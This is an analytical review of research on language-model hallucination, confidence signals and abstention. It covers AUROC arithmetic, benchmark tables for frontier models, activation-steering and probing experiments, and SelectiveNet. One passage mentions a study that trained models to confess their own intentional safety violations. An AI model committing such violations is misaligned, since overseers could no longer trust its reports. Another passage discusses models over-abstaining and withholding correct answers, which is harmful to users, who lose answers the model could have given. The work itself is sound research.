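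The 5% target is a share of all questions, not of the answers given. After the cut, the system gives 41 answers, 36 right and 5 wrong, so about one answer in eight is still wrong. Reducing the selective risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong, to 5% would mean rejecting many more correct answers, about 97% of them with the same two distributions. That figure depends on the extreme upper ends of the distributions, which are invented.

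AUROC alone doesn't determine the loss. Suppose we know only the AUROC and that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. The cost of removing four fifths of the errors can then vary widely:

| AUROC | Correct answers lost in the simulation | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 38–66% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 10–38% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 0–13% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, the best case is a score with only two values, high and low. In the worst case, the score identifies 42% of the errors with certainty but can't distinguish the other 58% from correct answers. A model that makes many confident errors would produce a score like the second one.

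The simulation's figure for an AUROC of 0.71 is therefore reasonable, because any score with that AUROC loses more than a third of the correct answers. The requirement of an AUROC of 0.95 is less firm, because a score with a favourable shape could keep the loss to 5% at 0.875. On four-option questions, a model with 75% accuracy that uses its signal to choose its answers cannot exceed an AUROC of 0.944, which is just below that requirement.

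### The reported range of AUROC

Yona and colleagues survey the literature and find that AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. For this range they cite Farquhar and colleagues, whose average for semantic entropy was 0.79; Savage and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions; and Kang and colleagues, who reported 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, when it wrote biographies.

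None of these figures is above 0.79, so the upper part of the range has less visible support than the rest. The biography result comes from long-form writing, which is otherwise outside the scope of the argument, but it is relevant because the facts involved are obscure. Yona and colleagues describe their simulated 0.71 as consistent with the literature average, but the only broad average they quote is 0.79. At that value, removing four fifths of the errors also removes between 22% and 52% of the correct answers.

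The models behind these figures are from 2024 or earlier. Kumaran and colleagues' newer figure of 0.76 for Gemma 3 27B falls in the same range, but that model is fairly small. The range describes what common methods achieved on those models and can't be taken as an upper limit for later ones.

### Proofs, confident errors and confessions

Yona and colleagues also cite several proofs that hallucination is unavoidable. Xu and colleagues (2024) and Banerjee and colleagues (2025) prove that no computable model can learn every true function or verify every truth. They use diagonalisation and the halting problem, which are standard tools for showing that no program can solve certain problems. Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove that a calibrated model must hallucinate when it generates facts whose truth it can't infer from other facts.

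Proofs that errors are unavoidable don't limit the AUROC of a confidence score. A model never hallucinates if it always replies "I don't know", or if it recites a few memorised facts and declines everything else, so any such proof has to assume that the model keeps answering. The computability results also leave open whether the unavoidable errors are common or occur only on contrived questions.

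Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) come closest to supporting the argument. They prove that reducing hallucinations below a critical rate makes a model's output drastically less varied. This loss resembles a utility tax, but Yona and colleagues don't use the proof to calculate how many correct answers a question-answering system would lose.

Confident errors are more direct evidence. Simhi and colleagues, Taubenfeld and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues (all 2025) document models making errors with high confidence, which a threshold on that confidence can't remove. But the number of such errors matters more than their existence, since in the simulation the 5% target could be met even if a fifth of all errors were confident.

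Even if an error can't be detected from token probabilities or repeated samples, it may leave a trace elsewhere in the model. Yona and colleagues conclude that the information needed to separate errors from knowledge is often absent even from the model's internal states, based partly on evidence that probes generalise poorly to new data. But a probe's failure on new data shows only that one way of reading those states didn't generalise.

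Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to confess their own misbehaviour. According to Yona and colleagues, the models learned to confess intentional safety violations, but this did not transfer to hallucinations. They take this to mean that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. That explanation is possible and fits the conjecture well. But training on confessions may not teach a model to check its memory, which it would have to do to catch a misremembered date. It can report an intentional violation without this check because the violation is already in its plan. Failure to transfer is also weaker evidence than failure after direct training on marked factual errors would be.

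The last piece of indirect evidence from Yona and colleagues concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Several studies found that such reasoning often increases hallucination and makes models worse at abstaining. Yona and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards models for completing an answer. If they are right, these results are evidence about how models use their confidence signal, not about how good the signal is. Yona and colleagues also cite findings that reasoning models express their confidence better, even while they hallucinate more.

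### The empty corner on SimpleQA Verified

The most visible evidence comes from Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Yona and colleagues plot each model's accuracy on all questions against its selective accuracy, and they point out that the top-right corner, where both are high, is empty. Here are six of the 13 models:

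| Model | Coverage | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 23.1% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 42.2% | 10.2% | 32.0% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.0% | 10.2% | 73.8% | 12.1% |

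Most models answered nearly every question and were often wrong. The models that often abstained gave few correct answers, and many of their answers were still wrong. Claude Opus 4 declined almost two thirds of the questions and was wrong on 46% of the rest.

The empty corner is a poor test of discrimination, however, because reaching it also requires knowing nearly all the answers. A model that knows the answers to 55% of the questions can't answer more than 55% correctly, no matter how well it selects. With perfect selection, it would be at the top edge of the plot, slightly right of the middle. Haas and colleagues made the corner even harder to reach by favouring questions that three leading models had answered wrongly.

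No model came near the top edge either. But each model contributed only one point, at its default settings, and a model that attempts 99% of questions is hardly selecting at all. To judge the models that did abstain, we would need to know how many questions they would have got right if forced to answer, which the table doesn't report. Suppose every answer that Claude Opus 4 withheld would have been wrong. Its full-coverage accuracy would then be 19.2%, and at 35.5% coverage even the perfect-ordering oracle would reach only 54.1%, which is what the model achieved. Its ordering could then be perfect and its threshold merely too low. If many of the withheld answers would have been correct, its ordering was poor.

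A short instruction can also move a model most of the way across the plot without changing what it knows. Epoch AI, an independent research institute, reports in the notes to *SimpleQA Verified*, its version of the test, that when given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction describing the test as a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

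### Newer models on AA-Omniscience

A similar benchmark, AA-Omniscience from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has newer results for frontier models. Its index is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Declining doesn't change the score, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrong, answered partially or declined.

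Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found only three models with an index above zero in *AA-Omniscience*. The table combines their results with others from spring and autumn 2026. The shares of right and wrong answers can be calculated from the published index, accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
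| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 91% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, autumn 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |

Several rows support the claim that models have mainly learned more facts. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed the model's lead at launch mainly to its accuracy. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April but an index of only 20, compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 gives far fewer wrong answers than Grok 4 did, but its hallucination rate is slightly higher. It makes fewer mistakes because it can answer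 more questions correctly, not because it declines more of the ones it can't.

The two Gemini models from March suggest that models can separate their errors from their knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' figures, accuracy barely changed between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while wrong answers fell from about 40% of questions to 22%. If both models would get 56% right when forced to answer everything, then Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer half of the questions it would have got wrong and only 2% of those it would have got right. In the simulation, a model that withholds half of its errors also withholds about 20% of its correct answers.

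This does not necessarily imply an unusually high AUROC. If we treat the decision to answer or decline as a two-valued confidence score, its AUROC is (1 + r − w)/2, where r is the share of the model's correct answers that it gives and w is the share of its wrong answers that it gives. Under the same assumption, the AUROC for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.74. Even a moderate signal can remove the most doubtful answers while losing few correct ones.

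Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, is a bigger challenge to the argument. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised edition without the questions that had become too easy, it has an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. It therefore gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, which meets the simulation's error target. How many correct answers it gives up depends on the accuracy it would have if forced to answer everything, which the benchmark doesn't measure:

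| Assumed full-coverage accuracy | Correct answers lost | AUROC of the decision to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 0.93 |
| 68% | 14% | 0.86 |
| 75% | 22% | 0.80 |

The middle row assumes that Carbon would score as high as Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the list. On that assumption, Carbon's decisions would still separate right from wrong answers slightly better than the top of Yona and colleagues' range, and a graded score behind those decisions could separate them better still. If Carbon could correctly answer many of the questions it declines, its discrimination may be ordinary. Artificial Analysis tests only behaviour, so its figures don't show what determines when Carbon declines.

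A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. In September, the lowest rate on the original questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. On this benchmark, Carbon combines a low rate with many correct answers, which no model tested in 2025 did, so it falls in the previously empty region just below the top edge of the plot.

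Yona and colleagues recommend a test that would settle such cases. They say many claims of reduced hallucination reflect only a stricter threshold on the same signal, so developers should plot correct answers against errors across all thresholds and show that a new method gives more correct answers at the same error rate. Forced-answer accuracy for Carbon and its predecessor would be a first step.

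### What the conjecture denies, and what its authors propose

The central claim is a conjecture, which Yona and colleagues state at different strengths. Few would dispute the mildest form, that models may be unable to separate truths from errors perfectly. *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, claims that eliminating hallucinations requires aggressive abstention unless models can discriminate strongly between the two. Elsewhere, Yona and colleagues go further and call this abstention tax unavoidable. For a system that has to tolerate some errors anyway, it is more useful to ask how large the tax is, and the answer can vary by model.

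Models could have a confidence signal even if this argument is right. Yona and colleagues write of "robust evidence that models already possess accessible confidence signals". They cite research that found confidence-regulating neurons in language models, and training methods that use a model's own confidence as a reward. They think a model should use these signals to qualify its answers instead of choosing between answering without qualification and not answering.

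A model expresses *faithful uncertainty* when its wording matches its intrinsic confidence. Its intrinsic confidence in an answer is one minus the share of repeated samples that contradict it. The answer's decisiveness is the probability that a reader, judging from the wording alone, would give to its being correct. Faithfulness is one minus the gap between the two. Suppose a model says it is 90% sure that someone was born in 1961, but four of ten further samples give a different year. Its intrinsic confidence is 0.6 and its decisiveness is 0.9, so its faithfulness is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5 when faithfulness is averaged with equal weight on each confidence level. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

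Yona and colleagues consider this goal achievable because the wording has to match the model's own state, not the world. Suppose a model has 100 answers with a confidence of 0.6, and 60 of them are right. If it strictly abstains, it withholds all 60 correct answers. If it hedges, it can offer all 100 as guesses, and a reader who can check them gets the 60 that are right. Yona and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so a hedged error no longer counts as one. An error that a model repeats in every sample remains an "honest mistake", which only more knowledge can fix.

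Faithful hedging mostly moves the decision about which answers to trust to the reader. A reader who acts only on the confident answers is applying a threshold, and loses correct answers for the same reason as before. The hedges express how much the model's samples agree, so they can't separate correct answers from errors any better than that agreement does. They are valuable when the reader can verify a guess, or when software can respond to low confidence by running a search. They help much less when someone has to act on an answer at once.

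Teaching models to hedge is also difficult. A fixed set of training examples may label a fact as unknown when the model can recall it, or the reverse, because the correct label changes as the model learns. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to hedge based on surface cues, such as a rare name in the question, rather than on its own confidence.

### Whether better probes would find the truth

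Yona and colleagues discuss the opposing view that models represent truth internally, but current methods are too crude to extract it. On this view, tracking what is true helps a model predict text, so researchers should keep looking for better ways to extract it. They welcome the search, but object that it assumes a universal representation of truth that covers the whole long tail of rare facts. They doubt that such a representation exists, given the AUROC values they collected.

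The reply counts against a single truth detector for all subjects, but selective prediction doesn't need one. A hospital could fit a readout to graded medical answers and use it only on medical questions. Supporters of this approach would still have to show that the readout works on obscure facts, where a model may have learned its errors much as it learned its correct answers.

An existing method's AUROC is a lower bound on how well a model's errors can be separated from its correct answers, so it doesn't establish what the model fundamentally lacks. Another readout could do better. Failures by many different methods would be stronger evidence, but token probabilities, sample agreement and prompted confidence all draw on the same output distribution, so they aren't independent attempts. The defensible claim is that the usable information is limited, so that no practical readout trained on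 a realistic number of marked answers can separate the remaining errors from correct answers.

Researchers could test that claim by giving readouts more capacity and more marked answers until they stop improving, then repeating the exercise on newer models, including models trained to assess their own answers. If the AUROC on rare facts kept levelling off around 0.8, that would provide the support the conjecture now lacks. The values that Yona and colleagues collected are single measurements of particular methods on older models, so they can't show whether such a plateau exists.

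## The case that language models already have a confidence signal and use it

Yona and colleagues accept that language models have accessible confidence signals, and doubt only that the signals are sharp enough for selective prediction. Researchers at Google DeepMind go further and argue that models use such signals to decide whether to answer, even though no designer built the signals in.

The idea that models can judge their own answers goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. It found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open-ended questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then measured P(True), the probability the model assigned to that answer being correct. This worked better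 when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers. They also trained models to produce a built-in signal, P(IK), short for "I know", which uses only the question to estimate the probability that the model knows the answer. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint to a maths problem, as it should if it tracks what the model can answer.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that P(IK) carried over only partly to new tasks and was poorly calibrated on them. P(True) did worse than semantic entropy in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Kumaran and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on example answers preserves calibration, while reinforcement learning and training on preferences between answers make models overconfident.

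None of this work settles whether a model uses its confidence when choosing whether to answer.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase experiment, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, the benchmark SimpleQA Verified is based on, into four-option multiple-choice questions. They report results for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

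In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options, so the possibility of abstaining couldn't influence the two measures of confidence. The first, calibrated confidence, is the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. The scaling had to be strong because the raw probabilities were overconfident and differed from the actual accuracy by 24 to 39 percentage points on average. For the second, stated confidence, each model saw its own answer in a separate prompt and picked one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

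Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. Every question had a correct answer, but the prompt included a warning that some might not and that it was better to be safe. In all four models, lower confidence in Phase 1 predicted abstention in Phase 2. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effect of question difficulty, of the question's topic and wording, or of how well Wikipedia covers the subject.

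The fitted curve also gives an implicit threshold, the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. Gemma's was 38.6%, so it kept answering at quite low confidence. Its abstention rate fell gradually, from about 73% at 18 points below the threshold to about 27% at 18 points above it. Qwen's threshold was 67.5% and DeepSeek's was 74.2%. Kumaran and colleagues report a threshold of 77% for GPT-4o, but the coefficients of their regression on confidence alone imply 56%.

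The counts of right, wrong and withheld answers also make it possible to calculate how well the models selected:

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Oracle at that coverage | Errors removed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 100% | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 75.7% | 31% | 25% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 100% | 87% | 80% |
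| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 100% | 53% | 39% |

(For Gemma and Qwen, Kumaran and colleagues give selective accuracies of 60.5% and 73.1%, which don't match their own counts.)

Abstaining at random would remove equal shares of errors and correct answers, and these models did only somewhat better. GPT-4o removed under two thirds of its errors and lost more than half of its correct answers. The cautious prompt explains why the models abstained so often, but not why so many of the questions they skipped were ones they would have answered correctly.

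### Steering the activations

The first two phases give only correlations, so in Phase 3 Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal effect by intervening on the activations of one model, Gemma. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it had the option to abstain. On 25 of them, its best answer was far more probable than abstaining, and on the other 25 the two were almost equally probable. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's and treated the resulting vector as a direction from low to high confidence. They then added this vector, or its negative, to the activations at a single layer while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Even at full strength, the added vector was only 6% of the typical size of the activations.

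Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Damage to the network can't easily explain this, because damage probably wouldn't raise abstention when steering one way and lower it when steering the other.

Steering changed how often Gemma answered much more than how often its answers were right. Its selective accuracy was 59.2% when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them.

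In Phase 4, the prompt gave a threshold between 0 and 100% and instructed the model to answer only if its confidence was higher. This is easier to follow than a stated penalty for errors, which requires the model to work out the threshold itself. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. If a model followed the instruction exactly, one extra point of confidence would offset a one-point rise in the threshold. In Gemma it offset only 0.66 points, compared with 1.05 in DeepSeek, 1.49 in Qwen and 1.80 in GPT-4o. At 80% confidence, Gemma should answer whenever the threshold is below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 53.5%.

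Gemma may use its own confidence more than the 0.66 suggests. The regression uses confidence measured in Phase 1 under a different prompt, and noise in a predictor pulls its estimated effect towards zero. A more serious worry is that Gemma can apply its confidence to an instruction only under some phrasings. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

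### A signal that drives behaviour but says little about the truth

Surprisingly, Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that the activations behind these decisions contain a better estimate of correctness than the model's outputs do. They fitted probes to Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer, where they had also steered the model. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence and 0.53 for stated confidence, which was barely above chance.

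They then removed from the probe's correctness score whatever the two confidence measures explained. The remainder predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is about chance. So Gemma's abstentions follow its confidence and don't use any further information about which answers are right, at least none that this probe could find.

The linear probe's AUROC of 0.59 is a lower bound on what the activations at this token allow. Gemma computes its answer probabilities from the same activations, so an AUROC of at least 0.62 must be possible. The probe, fitted to about 2,000 answers, did not recover all of the signal. Still, the study gives no reason to expect much more from a better readout.

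These values are all low for Gemma, whose token probabilities reached 0.76 on trivia questions. The SimpleQA questions are harder, and the multiple-choice format limits discrimination, although the ceiling at Gemma's accuracy is still 0.86. Calibrated confidence did better in the other three models, at 0.68 to 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues report much higher values, 0.81 for Gemma and 0.90 for GPT-4o, on the separate questions used to fit the temperature. Fitting a single number can hardly cause so large a difference, and they don't explain it, so the lower figures from the test questions are safer to use.

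In every model, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the regression controlled for calibrated confidence, and in Gemma it was the better predictor of the two. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a second-order evaluation that contributes to the decision alongside the strength of the evidence for each option. Another possible explanation is a general tendency towards caution that affects both the rating and the choice to abstain. Either way, this is a problem for selective prediction, because Gemma withholds answers partly on the basis of a signal that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

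### The representation just after the answer

A second-order signal would arise after the answer is complete, so the last token before an answer may be the wrong place to look for self-knowledge. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced the source of a model's stated confidence by blocking attention between positions and by swapping or corrupting activations. They found that the model gathers information from the answer tokens, stores it at the first position after the answer, and retrieves it when prompted for a rating. The stored representation also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

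Kumaran and colleagues also studied error detection, asking whether the same representation helps a model catch its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly. It then saw each question again with its own answer, judged whether the answer was correct, and gave a second answer. The study focuses on Gemma's activations at the line break after the first answer. Because Gemma processes text from left to right, these activations can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later request to check them.

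Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. If it withheld every answer it rejected, it would still answer 91% of the questions, with a selective accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 83.3% for the oracle at that coverage. A simple self-check is close to ideal for a user who wants to discard only the worst tenth of the answers. Removing the two thirds of errors that pass the check would take a signal that better separates correct answers from wrong ones.

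Token probability can't explain Gemma's verdicts. Among the wrong answers, it predicted which ones Gemma would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74 and a probe at the line break reached 0.96. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's internal evaluation contains more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does.

That conclusion goes too far, because the 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, which is often mistaken. The probe shows that Gemma's verdict on an answer is largely determined before the request to check it. A probe could predict the verdicts perfectly and still give no information about which of the endorsed answers are wrong.

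The second answers are better evidence, since they are either right or wrong. Self-correction raised Gemma's accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, and roughly a third of the changes produced a correct answer. Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which changes would succeed. The probe did, but with an AUROC of only 0.61 on 856 revised errors.

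The probe seems to register more than how well Gemma knows the subject, because it still improved predictions after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for P(IK). They estimated P(IK) for each question as the share of 20 sampled answers that were correct. They also point out that the weight vectors of the verdict probe and a P(IK) probe are almost perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because perpendicular probes can still give correlated scores when the activations are correlated.

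The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, on the same kind of trivia questions. The probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the model's outputs. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma, but not Qwen, on the neutral items of MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The probe's AUROC was 0.86, while the outputs were at chance. However, the directions that predicted successful correction differed between the two tasks, so a developer couldn't fit one such probe and use it for every task.

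To test causation, they replaced the answer tokens with averages over other questions, which nearly eliminated Gemma's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Putting back the original activations at only the line break, in one middle layer, restored about 74% of that ability. Deleting the information there from an otherwise intact model had no effect, apparently because the last answer token carries the same information. Deleting it at both positions reduced the ability more than deleting it at the last answer token alone. These results show that the line break can transmit what Gemma needs to detect errors, but they don't prove that it transmits an evaluation of the answer. The restored activations may also contain the answer itself, which later layers could evaluate.

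Gemma was also better at detecting errors that were not its own. Its sensitivity, measured as d′, was 2.57 when GPT-4o supplied plausible wrong answers and the prompt attributed them to a "candidate", compared with 1.67 for Gemma's own answers. A d′ of zero means no ability to distinguish right from wrong answers. The sceptics would predict this difference, because a model's own mistakes are the ones that its stored knowledge makes plausible.

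### What models can report about their own activations

In neurofeedback, people see a measure of their brain activity as it changes and can learn to influence it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this technique to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They picked a direction in a model's activation space and showed the model sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. Each sentence had a label, 0 or 1, indicating whether the model's activations for it were low or high along that direction. The model then had to label a new sentence.

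Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it was given more examples. It did best on the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. Among directions without a clear meaning, it was more accurate on those that explained more of the variation in its activations. Its accuracy was always well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve.

The models could also move their activations towards a requested label. The effect was fairly large when the models wrote their own sentence. It was much smaller when the experimenters supplied the sentence, and early layers then hardly changed. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the directions a model can report or control span a space with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space.

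Even within this narrow range, correct labels don't prove that a model inspects its activations. Each sentence determines the activations it produces, so the model could learn from the text alone that moral sentences get a 1, as could an outside observer. That would explain why the direction with a clear meaning was the easiest. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. They found the smallest effects on control when they supplied the sentence, which prevents the model from simply writing something that produces the right activations.

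Ji-An and colleagues experimented with morality and left confidence for future work. But if models can report only a few directions, we can't assume that a model can put its confidence into words just because a probe can find it.

### From steering to self-monitoring

For the purposes of selective prediction, a model monitors itself if some internal quantity tracks its chance of being right and also determines whether it answers. Steering tests only the second condition. A vector that changes abstention could represent something other than confidence, most plausibly the difficulty of the question or a readiness to refuse.

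Kumaran and colleagues controlled for question difficulty in their statistical analysis, and the effect of steering barely changed. But they compared each question with itself, with and without steering, so differences in difficulty between questions could not have produced the effect even without the control. The control therefore doesn't show what the vector represents. They balanced the two groups of 25 questions by which option Gemma chose, not by difficulty, so the high-confidence group may have contained easier questions.

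Activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted neither measure of confidence, which counts against the idea that the signal is just an impression of a hard topic. Difficulty is also only partly a rival explanation, because a model that abstains on questions it finds hard is already predicting selectively. Such a model would lack only the ability to respond differently to a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and Gemma showed that ability when it checked other people's answers.

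Readiness to refuse is harder to rule out as an explanation because of how the vector was built. Gemma's average confidence in its best answer was 64% in one group and 29% in the other, but its probability of abstaining also differed, at 12% and 27%. The vector is the difference between the two groups, so adding it to the activations might change abstention directly, without affecting any estimate of correctness.

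Kumaran and colleagues tried to settle this with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take. They attributed 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. However, they measured the shift as the change in the margin between the best option's probability and the probability of abstaining. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when that margin was negative. Anything that makes Gemma abstain more often must therefore lower the margin, including a greater readiness to refuse with no change in confidence, so the 67% figure isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

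Another of their results suggests that abstention depends on more than the two confidence measures capture. Even after Kumaran and colleagues removed everything those measures explained, Gemma's activations in Phase 1, when it could not abstain, predicted its later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77. Difficulty, wording and the full set of option probabilities accounted for almost none of this remaining signal. The researchers leave open what it is. It could be a richer form of confidence, or an inclination to reject all the options that is largely unrelated to the chance of being wrong.

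A cleaner experiment would build the vector from Phase 1, where abstaining isn't possible, using high- and low-confidence questions of equal difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues chose Phase 2 because steering vectors should come from the setting where researchers apply them. That is reasonable for producing an effect, but it makes the effect hard to interpret. If the new vector also changed Gemma's stated confidence and its willingness to answer open-ended questions, while a vector for refusing harmful requests did not, confidence would be the best explanation.

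## The case for building the signal in, and how it is done

A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. At each position, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model therefore learns to write "I don't know" where human writers did, which depends on what those writers knew or on their politeness. No term in the loss depends on whether the model itself could have answered. Supporters of built-in signals conclude that a confidence signal needs its own training objective.

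The weaker argument for building the signal in is that next-token training leaves a usable signal inside the network but doesn't teach the model to express it. The stronger argument adds that a dedicated objective makes the signal better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study by Kumaran and colleagues can't settle the weaker argument, because the models' developers had already trained them to follow instructions, and that training may have taught them to abstain.

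### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) removed this complication by training a 318-million-parameter model from scratch, with no further training afterward. They used 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China from antiquity to the early twentieth century. The language has many set phrases for ignorance, which makes expressions of doubt easy to count.

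The researchers wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented events, and 92 that attached an invented action to a real event. In one of the mixed prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057 and presents the art of flying. They measured the model's perplexity on each prompt. A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Mean perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented events, and 133 for mixed prompts.

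The model's writing didn't reflect this difference. As training went on, the perplexity gap between real and invented events widened on a small set of tracking prompts, but the share of outputs containing a phrase of doubt moved between about 2% and 8% with no trend. These phrases were more common on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the court officials in the training texts, who habitually say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. They treat the difference in rates as only suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

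The tests were repeated on English GPT-2 models and a Japanese model family. None of the eight models, which ranged from 110 million to 1.56 billion parameters, produced expressions of doubt where they were warranted. Six had lower perplexity on real events than on invented ones, and the two exceptions were the smallest Japanese models. Within GPT-2, the ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones grew with model size, from 1.7 to 2.5.

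This supports the modest version for small models. Gemma 3 27B is 17 times larger than the largest model here, and an ability that is absent at 1.5 billion parameters may appear at 27 billion. The perplexity figures are also for prompts the researchers wrote, so they show that a model recognises familiar history, which is easier than detecting that its own answer is wrong. And a study of models with no further training can't show what kind of further training is needed. Ordinary instruction tuning might be enough, without any training objective for confidence.

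### A reject option trained together with the classifier

The oldest designs come from image recognition. *SelectiveNet* gives one network three outputs, or heads, on top of shared layers: f predicts the class, g gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether to accept that prediction, and h predicts the class again. Training minimises

½ [ r(f, g) + λ · max(0, c − φ(g))² ] + ½ r(h)

Here r(f, g) is the selective risk with soft acceptances. It is the average loss on the training images, with each image's loss multiplied by its value of g, divided by the coverage φ(g). The coverage is the average of g, and c is the coverage the designer wants.

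Without the squared term, the network could keep its loss low by accepting only a few easy images. The weight λ is 32, so with a target of 80% and an actual coverage of 70%, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. The third head, h, has to classify every image, which prevents the shared layers from learning only from the images that g accepts early in training. The finished system doesn't use h.

At inference, the network answers if g exceeds a threshold. The designer sets the threshold on unlabelled images, because coverage on new data differs slightly from coverage in training. A network trained for 75% coverage on CIFAR-10 accepted 80% of the test images before this adjustment.

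The rationale is that a network that has to answer only some of the questions can specialise in them. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who designed it, compare it to a student who must answer five of ten exam questions and studies only the five easiest topics. On CIFAR-10 the method reduced selective risk a little compared with an ordinary network that selects by its highest class probability:

| Coverage | Ordinary network | SelectiveNet | Oracle |
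|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 0% |
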